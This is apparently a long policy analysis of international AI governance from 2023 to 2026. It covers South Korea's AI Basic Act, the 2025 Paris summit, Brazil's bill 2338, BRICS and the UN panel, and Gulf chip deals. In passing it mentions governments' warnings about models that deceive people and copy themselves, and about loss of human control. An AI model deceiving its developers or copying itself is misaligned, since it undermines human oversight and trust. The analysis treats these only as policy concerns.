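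When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Schwab and colleagues estimated that Korean developers were still below the threshold in July 2026. The first companies to trigger the duty are therefore likely to be foreign, so South Korea could legislate on frontier risk with little burden on Naver or Samsung.

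The law's penalties are light. It has no criminal sanctions, and a company is fined only if it ignores an order to correct a problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. Foreign firms may have to name a Korean representative once their annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won, and for a firm of that size the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT also promised at least a year without fines. Industry had asked for more, but the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

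IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government deliberately neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. This is hard to dispute for the law's first year. But Schwab and colleagues found binding, economy-wide duties on AI providers to assess systemic risk only in the EU and South Korea, so even a weak statute is more than other middle powers have. A later government could also strengthen the existing law by raising the fines or lowering the threshold.

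### Homegrown models move to the front

Safety kept its place in Korean law, but most of the political effort went into growth. The government had already renamed the law's central oversight body, the National AI Committee, as the National AI *Strategy* Committee. In autumn 2025 South Korea hosted the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States and China. Leaders there adopted an AI initiative for 2026–2030 whose main goals were growth, wider skills and investment in infrastructure. The initiative was close to the Seoul formula, but with safety less prominent. Amendments to the AI Basic Act that took effect on 21 July 2026 followed the same order of priorities. They required public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and added support for people at a disadvantage in using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’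 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

The American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026 strengthened the argument for this policy. Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy council, said in August that such controls could return at any time and that Korea must keep building its own capabilities. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) adds that Ha wanted to review whether the state's Korean foundation model project could still narrow the gap with the frontier. This sovereignty frame is very different from the concerns ministers had in 2024.

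Some legislators were returning to those earlier worries. Members of parliament proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Several would ease the burden on industry, for example by exempting simple photo edits from AI labels. One from the governing Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Another, from the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the existing law deals with high-impact AI only in general terms and lacks a proper safety system for high-risk models. The Act's 10^26 clause was meant to provide much of that system, so the sponsors evidently did not expect it to be enough.

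## Paris, 2025: India co-chairs and risk recedes from the text

In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron of France co-chaired the Paris summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS; Britain had capped its summit at 100 people. Safety was now one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The agenda did not mention AI escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," said Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, shortly before it opened.

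India co-chaired the summit, and one of its officials, Abhishek Singh, led a working group on AI governance with a French diplomat, Henri Verdier. They describe the group's work in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. In the group, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months looking for points of consensus and trying to map the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

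Little of this work reached the summit's main text. In the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February, governments wrote that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version they only "take notes" of discussions in other forums. It isn't clear who wanted the change. India did win the right to host the next summit, which Modi announced in Paris, according to the Indian prime minister's office release *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*.

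### The only risk named is to information

The governments called their text the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. (Leaders issued a separate call for control of frontier AI in Paris in November 2026.) In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the word "risks" appears once, where signatories promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. They did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons, misalignment or loss of control. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but only as part of a longer list of qualities that included openness and inclusiveness. They wrote more about digital divides, energy use and the effects of AI on work.

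At Bletchley Park, governments had said that frontier developers have a special responsibility for safety. The Paris statement does not repeat this or hold anyone else in particular responsible. Its signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and ask companies for nothing new. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready by the Paris meeting, but the statement does not mention thresholds.

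The actions are mostly study and discussion. Governments backed a network of observatories to track AI's effect on jobs, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel.

The statement's language on access is firmer. It says "founding members have launched" a public-interest AI platform and incubator, which would support projects in data, model development, computing power, talent and financing. Earlier summits had offered developing countries general encouragement, so an organisation was an advance, although the statement gives no budget and does not guarantee any country a share.

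### Middle powers and China sign without Washington or London

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian list, so one may have been added late. But a year later, Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* still put the number of countries at 58.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
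|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |

The US government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The closest thing to an explanation is Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the summit (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025), although he did not discuss the wording of the statement. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also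 offered other countries partnership with the United States and told them that working with authoritarian regimes never benefits them in the long term.

CSIS reports that American officials disliked the summit text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a Times report, published during the summit, that Washington had told the organisers to leave out existential risk, environmental effects and the United Nations. If that is right, the Americans got one of their three demands. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it cites UN resolutions and has a passage on energy. The hosts may have been as responsible as Washington for that omission, given what Bouverot had said about loss of control.

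Nawar offers another explanation, that the statement could lead to supranational limits on the United States. The text creates no such limits. At most, Washington may have disliked a move in that direction, since the signatories supported a global dialogue on governance at the UN.

British ministers explained themselves more fully. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Feryal Clark said that Britain had "worked hard" for wording that balanced opportunity with security, but had not reached agreement on every part (Clark, 2025). Another minister objected in a letter that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security" (Twycross, 2025). Britain signed separate summit agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's impact on the workforce.

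Downing Street also denied following the Trump administration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Some observers doubted the official reasons, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. But ministers had complained mainly about what the statement left out, so his criticism does little to undermine their explanation. Their stated aims also differed from Vance's, since Britain wanted more on security and he wanted less regulation.

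India, Brazil, South Korea and the UAE supported the document alongside China, while the United States, home to most leading AI companies, did not. The supporters were hardly a new bloc, since signing required almost nothing of them and even close partners of Washington such as South Korea and Japan signed. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that the United States and Britain had the strongest technical expertise on the main AI security problems. The middle powers had agreed on a text without Washington, but they had not shown that they could agree on one that would affect an American developer.

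### What Modi told the summit

Modi opened with an example of bias. He said that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will most likely draw a right-handed person, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He called for data sets free from bias and for technology "rooted in local ecosystems", according to the address published by PMO India.

Modi then defined governance more broadly than the British agenda of 2023, in which it had mainly meant controlling what the strongest developers did. He said the world needed common standards to "address risks, and build trust", but that governance also had to promote innovation and ensure "access to all, especially in the Global South", where countries lacked computing power, talent, data and money. Under this definition, a scheme that made models safer but left India without computing power would be incomplete.

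Modi recommended open-source systems because they "enhance trust and transparency". This is a reasonable argument for inspecting models and adapting them to Indian languages, but he did not mention the risk that such systems could be misused. He listed cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes as dangers but, unlike the Indian minister at Bletchley Park, did not say who should be held responsible for them.

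Modi called unemployment AI's "most feared disruption" but said that technology had always changed work without ending it, so governments should invest in retraining. Vance, who spoke later, said he appreciated the point and went further, promising that AI would "never replace human beings". The historical record only partly supports Modi's argument. Displaced workers found new jobs in the past because machines still could not do some tasks, and a system that matched people at most mental work would leave far fewer such tasks.

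Near the end he did acknowledge that "some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," and answered that only humans held the key to their collective future. This could be read as reassurance or as a call to stay in charge, but he proposed no test, limit or duty on developers that would help people stay in charge.

Modi also used the summit to promote India's own technology. He described its cheap public digital infrastructure, a language model under development for its many languages, and a scheme that gives start-ups and researchers affordable computing power, and he offered to share this experience with other countries.

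### A safety report that the statement does not mention

On the Thursday before the leaders met, Yoshua Bengio presented the first full International AI Safety Report at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley Park. "Proof is steadily appearing of additional risks, like biological attacks or cyberattacks," he said, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. He feared that people could lose control of AI systems in the longer term. Wildeford writes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the report describes methods for managing these risks as early-stage but able to improve.

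The Paris statement does not mention the report, as Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary*. Timing is a poor excuse, because an interim version had been available since the previous May. India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the UAE all had nominees on the report's advisory panel, and all signed the statement, which lists science among its three main principles. Some may have preferred the planned UN panel to a project that Britain had started, but they could have cited both.

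The report received little more attention in the programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers put discussion of it in a back room, and that presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. He and other safety researchers had expected France to change the priorities but still respect the process that began at Bletchley Park.

### Did the summit miss its purpose?

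Many of those researchers thought the omissions were dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign, CSIS reports.

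Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a company statement, he predicted that AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027. He wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans, and to help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities.

The critics are right about the text, but it is less clear whether Paris set safety work back. Transformer's claim that the summit entirely ignored the Seoul promises is a little too strong. Governments at least noted the companies' commitments, and Wildeford credits Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI with making new ones in the run-up, while asking why France's Mistral had none. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The statement does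 list those summits among the meetings it commends, but it does not build on the warnings they produced.

Some critics of the summit did not want to bring back the language of extinction. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from existential threats but still called the meeting a missed opportunity. A commentary in Tech Policy Press described existential risk as a distraction, but counted help with biological weapons and cyberattacks among the "real and urgent risks" of advanced models. Even if loss of control was science fiction, as Bouverot suggested, that was no reason for the hosts to drop misuse, which governments had described in detail nine months earlier.

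The hosts' political answer, though they never put it this bluntly, was that most countries will not support AI governance that offers them nothing. In an article before the summit, Bouverot wrote that she wanted to reconcile innovation with "the imperatives of sovereignty and social and environmental responsibility". Pouget (2024) had also observed, in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, that many countries most feared missing AI's opportunities. These countries might have been wary of Amodei's alternative agenda because its first priority was for democracies to keep the lead in AI, partly by controlling the chip supply chain. A government still trying to buy chips could easily see that as another barrier.

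The list of signatories gives the hosts' argument some support, since about twice as many countries signed as at Bletchley Park. But India, Indonesia and Nigeria had already signed two texts about severe dangers in return for little more than kind words, so they evidently did not need a material benefit to endorse a warning. The hosts' argument makes more sense for governance that places a burden on countries, such as accepting inspections or delaying the use of a profitable model. The hosts asked for nothing of that kind in Paris, so the summit did not test whether an offer of access could have persuaded countries to agree to it.

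Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, had suggested before the summit that countries could commit to good safety practice in return for help with AI. The leaders adopted the offer of help without this condition.

How much the offer was worth depends largely on Current AI, a partnership to fund public-interest projects that began on the summit's second day. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) gives its initial funding as $400 million, from the French and other governments, philanthropists, and companies including Google and Salesforce. The partnership hoped to reach $2.5 billion within five years. Macron said it would give many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power, but its launch announcement lists data, openness and accountability as its three areas of work. Accountability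 includes auditing AI systems, so some of the money could also support safety.

Current AI's starting sum was roughly four times the £80 million announced for AI in Africa at Bletchley Park, though Current AI did not reserve it for poorer countries. It was far smaller than the €109 billion of investment in French AI that Macron announced at the same summit. Private investment and public-interest grants have different purposes, but the gap gives some idea of where the hosts put most of their effort. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of large technology companies, later wrote that Macron's boasts about French firms had overshadowed the public-interest theme in news coverage.

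Current AI launched with nine country partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. India, the summit's co-chair, is not on Current AI's own list, and neither are Brazil, South Korea or the UAE. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* includes India among the backers, but the article counts nine governments and then names ten, so Current AI's list is probably correct.

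Researchers who cared most about equity were also dissatisfied. David Leslie, who works on AI ethics, told Euronews (2025) that the summit should have spent more time on fair terms of trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and on access to computing power. By that standard, the summit had dropped the warnings about risk and made only a modest start on the equity agenda meant to replace them.

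Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a different lesson from the failure. He advised against steering the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risk with inclusion and growth would weaken the results on all three. He wanted a separate process for the most dangerous capabilities, led at first by American and British experts, with countries such as Singapore helping to bring China and the West together. A narrow group might well agree on more, but it would leave India and Brazil where they already stood in relation to the network of safety institutes, with a vote on access and no part in testing the models.

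## Brazil, BRICS and the United Nations, 2024–2025

Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Park and Paris texts but did not join any of the initiatives that began in Seoul. Its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, could make his case in two other forums that Brazil chaired: the G20 group of large economies in 2024 and BRICS in 2025. BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and later added South Africa. The South Centre also lists Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as current members.

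A few firms in a few countries control AI. Brazil argues that when those countries write the rules in groups they convene themselves, the rules lack legitimacy because most of the people affected have no say. It concludes that AI should be governed through the United Nations, where every state has a seat.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2024, Lula complained that AI was concentrating in a few companies in even fewer countries, and called for intergovernmental governance that included every state. He was blunter at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that he warned there against AI becoming a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires". In both speeches, the danger lay in who owned the technology. Lula returned to AI in New Delhi in February 2026 and again that September.

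The point about legitimacy is clearest in the AI governance statement that BRICS leaders issued at the Rio summit. They wrote that the spread of separate governance initiatives could worsen "the legitimacy gap of global governance on digital matters". They did not name the AI summits, but the summits fit the description.

### What G20 and BRICS leaders wrote

G20 digital ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, in September 2024 and discussed AI under the heading of "inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction". G20 leaders kept to that theme two months later in the three paragraphs on AI in their Rio declaration. The BRICS statement is only about AI and is several pages long.

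| | G20 leaders, November 2024 (AI paragraphs) | BRICS leaders, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Bias, loss of privacy, digital divides, risks to workers | The same, plus disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, environmental damage and technological dependence |
| Held responsible | No one in particular | Governments above all, each under its own laws |
| Action requested | More discussion of international governance, with "pro-innovation" regulation | Governance through the UN, open-source development, inclusive technical standards |
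| Offered to countries without frontier AI | Capacity building | Access to AI technology, "critical components" and finance, with no sums |

Loss of control and catastrophic misuse do not appear in the G20's AI paragraphs or the BRICS statement. BRICS leaders did write about "malicious uses", but their examples were fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. A computer attack can be catastrophic, but listed with fraud and cybercrime it sounds more like ordinary crime. The leaders promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks" without saying what the long-term ones were. They came closest to loss of control when they wrote that they wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", but they did not suggest that humans might lose it.

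Six of the eleven BRICS members, including Brazil, India and China, had signed the warning about catastrophic AI risk at Bletchley Park, so they were familiar with the subject when they left it out of the BRICS statement.

The omission is most striking in the passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. BRICS leaders asked for "a prudent approach" to AGI because they worried that, in the hands of a few, it could deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence. They also wanted AGI research to help speed up growth, especially in developing economies. Their worry is reasonable if the owners of an AGI control it. If nobody controls the system, sharing it more widely does not help, and spreading the ability to build one would give more developers the chance to lose control of theirs.

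G20 and BRICS leaders also differed over the role of the UN. The G20 recognised it "alongside other existing fora". BRICS leaders wanted global governance "with the United Nations at its core" and wrote that countries must avoid duplicated efforts "at all costs". They probably differed because the United States and its G7 partners belong to the G20 but not to BRICS. Those countries had forums of their own to protect, including the AI summits and the network of safety institutes.

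The BRICS statement on AI governance is a poor guide to what middle powers would write by themselves, because China belongs to BRICS. The consultancy Trivium China headlined its analysis *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025). Brazil could want the UN because it gains a seat there that it lacks elsewhere, while China could want it because developing countries outnumber American allies there.

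Brazil was also using two clubs of countries to argue that such clubs should not govern AI, though it could fairly reply that both texts pointed towards a wider body. A more serious difficulty is that BRICS leaders wanted UN governance to "respect sovereignty" and operate under national regulatory frameworks, with every country free to write its own rules. On those terms the UN can host discussions and help countries build capacity, but it cannot compel a company in California or Hangzhou to do anything. The arrangement Brazil proposed would therefore leave in place most of the concentrated power that had led it to turn to the UN.

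Open-source AI was the more practical answer to concentration, and *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), from Brazil's state news agency, led with it. Like Narendra Modi in Paris, BRICS leaders argued that openness lets outsiders inspect and audit a system, but did not discuss misuse of open models.

### Bill 2338

At home, Brazil was working on a more specific measure, bill 2338, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023 and the Senate approved unanimously on 10 December 2024. The bill sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. The fullest account of the current text is a March 2026 technical note from CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that steers Brazil's internet policy.

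The top tier is "excessive risk", which the bill bans outright. It includes systems meant to help people make or spread images of child sexual abuse. Vilela adds systems that predict crimes and systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. It is unclear how far the last ban would bind the armed forces.

High-risk systems are legal but have extra governance duties. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* gives examples from critical infrastructure, selection and assessment of people, the courts and health care. Regulators could later add to the list of high-risk systems. Most other systems have light duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. Vilela counts "medium" and "low" as separate tiers, but CGI.br describes the remaining systems as one lightly regulated group.

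Under Article 12, a developer "may" assess a system's risk before release but does not have to, which weakens the sorting of systems by risk. Developers who do the assessment get some regulatory advantages. CGI.br calls it contradictory to make the assessment optional, since it shows whether a system is legal and which duties apply. It wants to change "may" to "must", with a simpler procedure for small firms.

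The bill treats general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, separately from these tiers. A committee transcript from the Senado Federal shows senators extending the duties in Article 30 from general-purpose to generative AI. They also added a requirement that developers whose models pose "systemic risk" write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for others who build on, distribute or use the models. These documents would help a hospital choose a system, but they would be much less useful against a model that deceives its own developer, because the developer can only document what it has noticed. Even so, the clause gives Brazilian law a category for the most powerful models, and a later government could add stronger duties to it.

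None of this is in force. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023), where it waited for a report from the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with Ribeiro that the report would be presented on 19 May 2026 and the vote held on 27 May (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026), but neither happened on time. On 9 June Motta told journalists that the report was unfinished and that he still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

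Disagreement among deputies over sensitive provisions and the 2026 election have both contributed to the delay. So has a companion bill, which the government sent to Congress in December 2025 to set up the regulatory system, with the data protection authority, ANPD, as coordinator. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* notes that if the Chamber makes significant changes to the AI bill, the Senate must vote on it again. The law firm expected the AI bill to slip to 2027 if it missed a window that closed in August.

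Brazilian regulators have meanwhile acted without it. TozziniFreire describes a medical council rule that leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor, and a supervised trial in which ANPD works with three companies until December 2026. One of the three, Metatext, sells a product for securing autonomous AI agents, a subject closer to the debate over frontier AI than anything BRICS leaders wrote, though the project is small.

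### Where the bill and the diplomacy part ways

The two sets of texts share most of their concerns. Senators and BRICS leaders both worried about bias, wanted payment for creators whose work trains AI, and wanted to help domestic industry. The bill, for instance, encourages public bodies to buy Brazilian AI systems. The main difference is who has to act. BRICS leaders gave governments the leading role and stayed vague about companies, whereas the bill sets duties for developers, distributors and users of AI systems.

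BRICS leaders went further than Brazil's senators on two subjects, fake content and the protection of workers. The leaders called fake content a significant threat to the integrity of information. Seven months earlier, Brasil de Fato reported, the Senate's rapporteur had removed that risk from the test for high-risk systems at the opposition's request, along with a related duty on developers before commercial release. BRICS leaders also called it "imperative" to safeguard workers. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes how senators had softened the bill before the vote, partly by removing protections for workers.

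Lula's government negotiates abroad, but a Congress it does not control writes the law, so it would be unfair to call this hypocrisy. Still, a partner that reads the BRICS text as a preview of Brazilian law would overestimate what Congress will accept. Catastrophic risk differs because Brazil's diplomats did not raise it and the bill touches on it only through the systemic-risk clause. Neither the diplomats nor Congress has therefore given the other much reason to take it up.

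### How governments built the UN route

The UN process began with two General Assembly resolutions in 2024. The United States drafted the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China drafted the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, perhaps because neither asked much of governments. In September 2024 governments agreed to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They settled the terms of both in resolution 79/325, in August 2025.

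The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its mandate, as quoted by the South Centre, is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and to inform capacity-building. Members therefore depend on what others have published. The mandate does not include testing models, so the panel may not learn of worrying results that companies keep private.

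Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report has the same limitation, but the UN panel has a much broader scope, which includes AI's benefits. In March 2026 the panel elected Bengio as co-chair, alongside the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its first findings came later that year.

Governments meet at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to "discuss international cooperation" and share practices and lessons. Companies, researchers and civil society also take part. The panel presents its report there, and the two co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador for the first session, write a summary. The summary belongs to the co-chairs, so governments do not have to sign it, and one that dislikes a passage has no need to withhold its signature. Governments launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and held the first session in Geneva in July 2026. The next is due in New York.

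The voluntary Global Fund for AI that UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested in 2025 remains a proposal. It is meant to give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models.

### Does universal membership bring legitimacy?

The strongest argument for working through the UN is that smaller forums leave out many governments. In Seoul, a small group of leaders offered everyone else a place in "conversations". A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it, and enforcement will sometimes matter a great deal, for instance if a terrorist group runs a stolen model in a data centre in a country that was not invited. The South Centre makes the more practical argument that scattered forums with overlapping agendas marginalise developing countries' priorities, and that a single process would make better use of limited resources.

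Giving every state a seat still leaves many of the people affected without a say. The South Centre complains that visas and travel make Geneva and New York hard to reach for delegates from poorer countries, and it wants later sessions held in the Global South. The vote to appoint the panel's members, on 12 February 2026, passed by 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

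The United States cast one of the two votes against, which is a much bigger problem for Brazil's argument than the missing 70. Legitimacy matters mainly because it makes states more willing to comply, and the state with the most frontier developers has rejected even a panel that reads and summarises research. A UN text could have the support of nearly every government and still not change what developers in San Francisco do.

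Some supporters also expect more from the UN than its mandates allow. Derechos Digitales' *AI Impact Summit* (2026), a commentary by a Latin American digital-rights group, criticises the summits for producing only voluntary commitments and welcomes the UN process as a way to define limits on harmful uses of AI. But the Dialogue can only discuss such limits and, like the summits, cannot oblige anyone to act.

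The usual objection to the UN is that, with 193 members, frontier risk will be one item among dozens and few delegations will have come to discuss it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar argument after the Paris summit about mixing extreme risk with inclusion and growth. Preparations for the Dialogue partly support this objection. The co-chairs proposed four clusters of topics for a two-day meeting: AI's opportunities and implications, bridging divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Frontier risk falls under the third, along with everything else that can go wrong with a model. In January 2026, the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, spoke jointly with China about their lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills. The South Centre wants development to be part of every theme.

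It is less clear that having more members dilutes a group's warnings, because the smallest groups have not written the sharpest ones. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries wrote vaguely of a "broad range of risks", while 27 countries signed the ministers' statement, which described models that deceive people and copy themselves. The eleven members of BRICS also wrote less about catastrophe than the 28 countries at Bletchley Park. The host and the drafters seem to have mattered more than the number of countries. Britain wanted a warning and got one from a mixed group of rich and poor countries, while the BRICS text dealt with access and concentration, as Brazil wanted.

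That comparison is limited because none of these texts required governments to do much. In talks on substantial obligations, such as inspections or a cap on training runs, each additional government could hold out for concessions, so a universal body would probably be slow. It might be much too slow for a technology that changes within months.

The panel is less exposed to this problem than the Dialogue because its members do not negotiate as governments. A strong chapter on loss of control could reach delegations from countries that have never sent anyone to a safety summit. But testing dangerous models requires secrecy, expensive computing and the developers' cooperation, which a small network can arrange more easily than a body of 193 countries. Brazil could seek to join the existing network of institutes without giving up its position on the UN, because BRICS leaders accepted "complementary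 roles" for regional and other frameworks.

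## The Gulf states: computing power, partnership with Washington and safety pledges

In July 2025 the UAE and the other BRICS members issued a leaders' statement that warned of technological dependence and asked for UN governance of AI. Two months earlier the UAE's president had joined Donald Trump in Abu Dhabi to unveil a huge data-centre campus for American companies. The campus came with conditions that the United States can enforce, while the BRICS statement is unenforceable.

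### Capital, energy and land in exchange for chips

The Gulf monarchies have plenty of the money, electricity and land needed to train and run large models, but they lack advanced chips. Since October 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to ship these chips to parts of the Middle East, as Freifeld reported in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*. Washington feared that the chips would end up in China, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

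Of the Gulf states, the UAE has the most to bargain with. The US government values Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. In July 2026 a consortium that includes MGX, an Emirati investment company, completed its purchase of Aligned, an American data-centre operator, in a deal valued at $40 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the country's main AI company, so he is involved in both the business and the security promises.

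Saudi Arabia started later, launching the state-backed company Humain in May 2025. Bahrain is much smaller and matters mainly as a site for facilities such as an Amazon data centre. Qatar has natural gas, a large sovereign wealth fund and a long record of mediating regional wars.

### What Washington granted, and on what terms

The May 2025 agreement covers a 5-gigawatt campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 builds it and American companies help operate it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The two governments would also strengthen know-your-customer rules, which require cloud providers to check who is renting their machines. They reserved the computing power for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers.

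In return, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Star reports that its investment must match the chip shipments dollar for dollar.

In November 2025 the US government let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", The National reported in *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

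Under a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, the Emirati government and a list of approved companies can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. According to Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, the UAE became the first Arab state in the export category that allows this. Saudi Arabia did not get the same status.

Even for the UAE, the permission is narrower than the headlines suggested. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the licence requirement for every company not on its list, and the government's exemption does not cover state-owned corporations. The list includes two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which no longer need licences (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). But both must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. This advance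 permission, which may not last, falls short of sovereign AI.

### How much of it exists

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt computing cluster. In December 2026 its developer completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus's planned capacity (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*), though the buildings may not yet be full of working chips. At full size the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE now uses (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

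Saudi Arabia's Humain plans more than 6 GW of data-centre capacity (Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026), but the parts with firm dates are far smaller. Systems with AMD chips are already serving customers (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW more with Nvidia, with 50 MW reserved for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). A 500 MW centre with Elon Musk's xAI was still only planned in 2025 (Newsio, *U.S. Greenlights AI Chip Exports to Gulf Tech Giants*, 2025).

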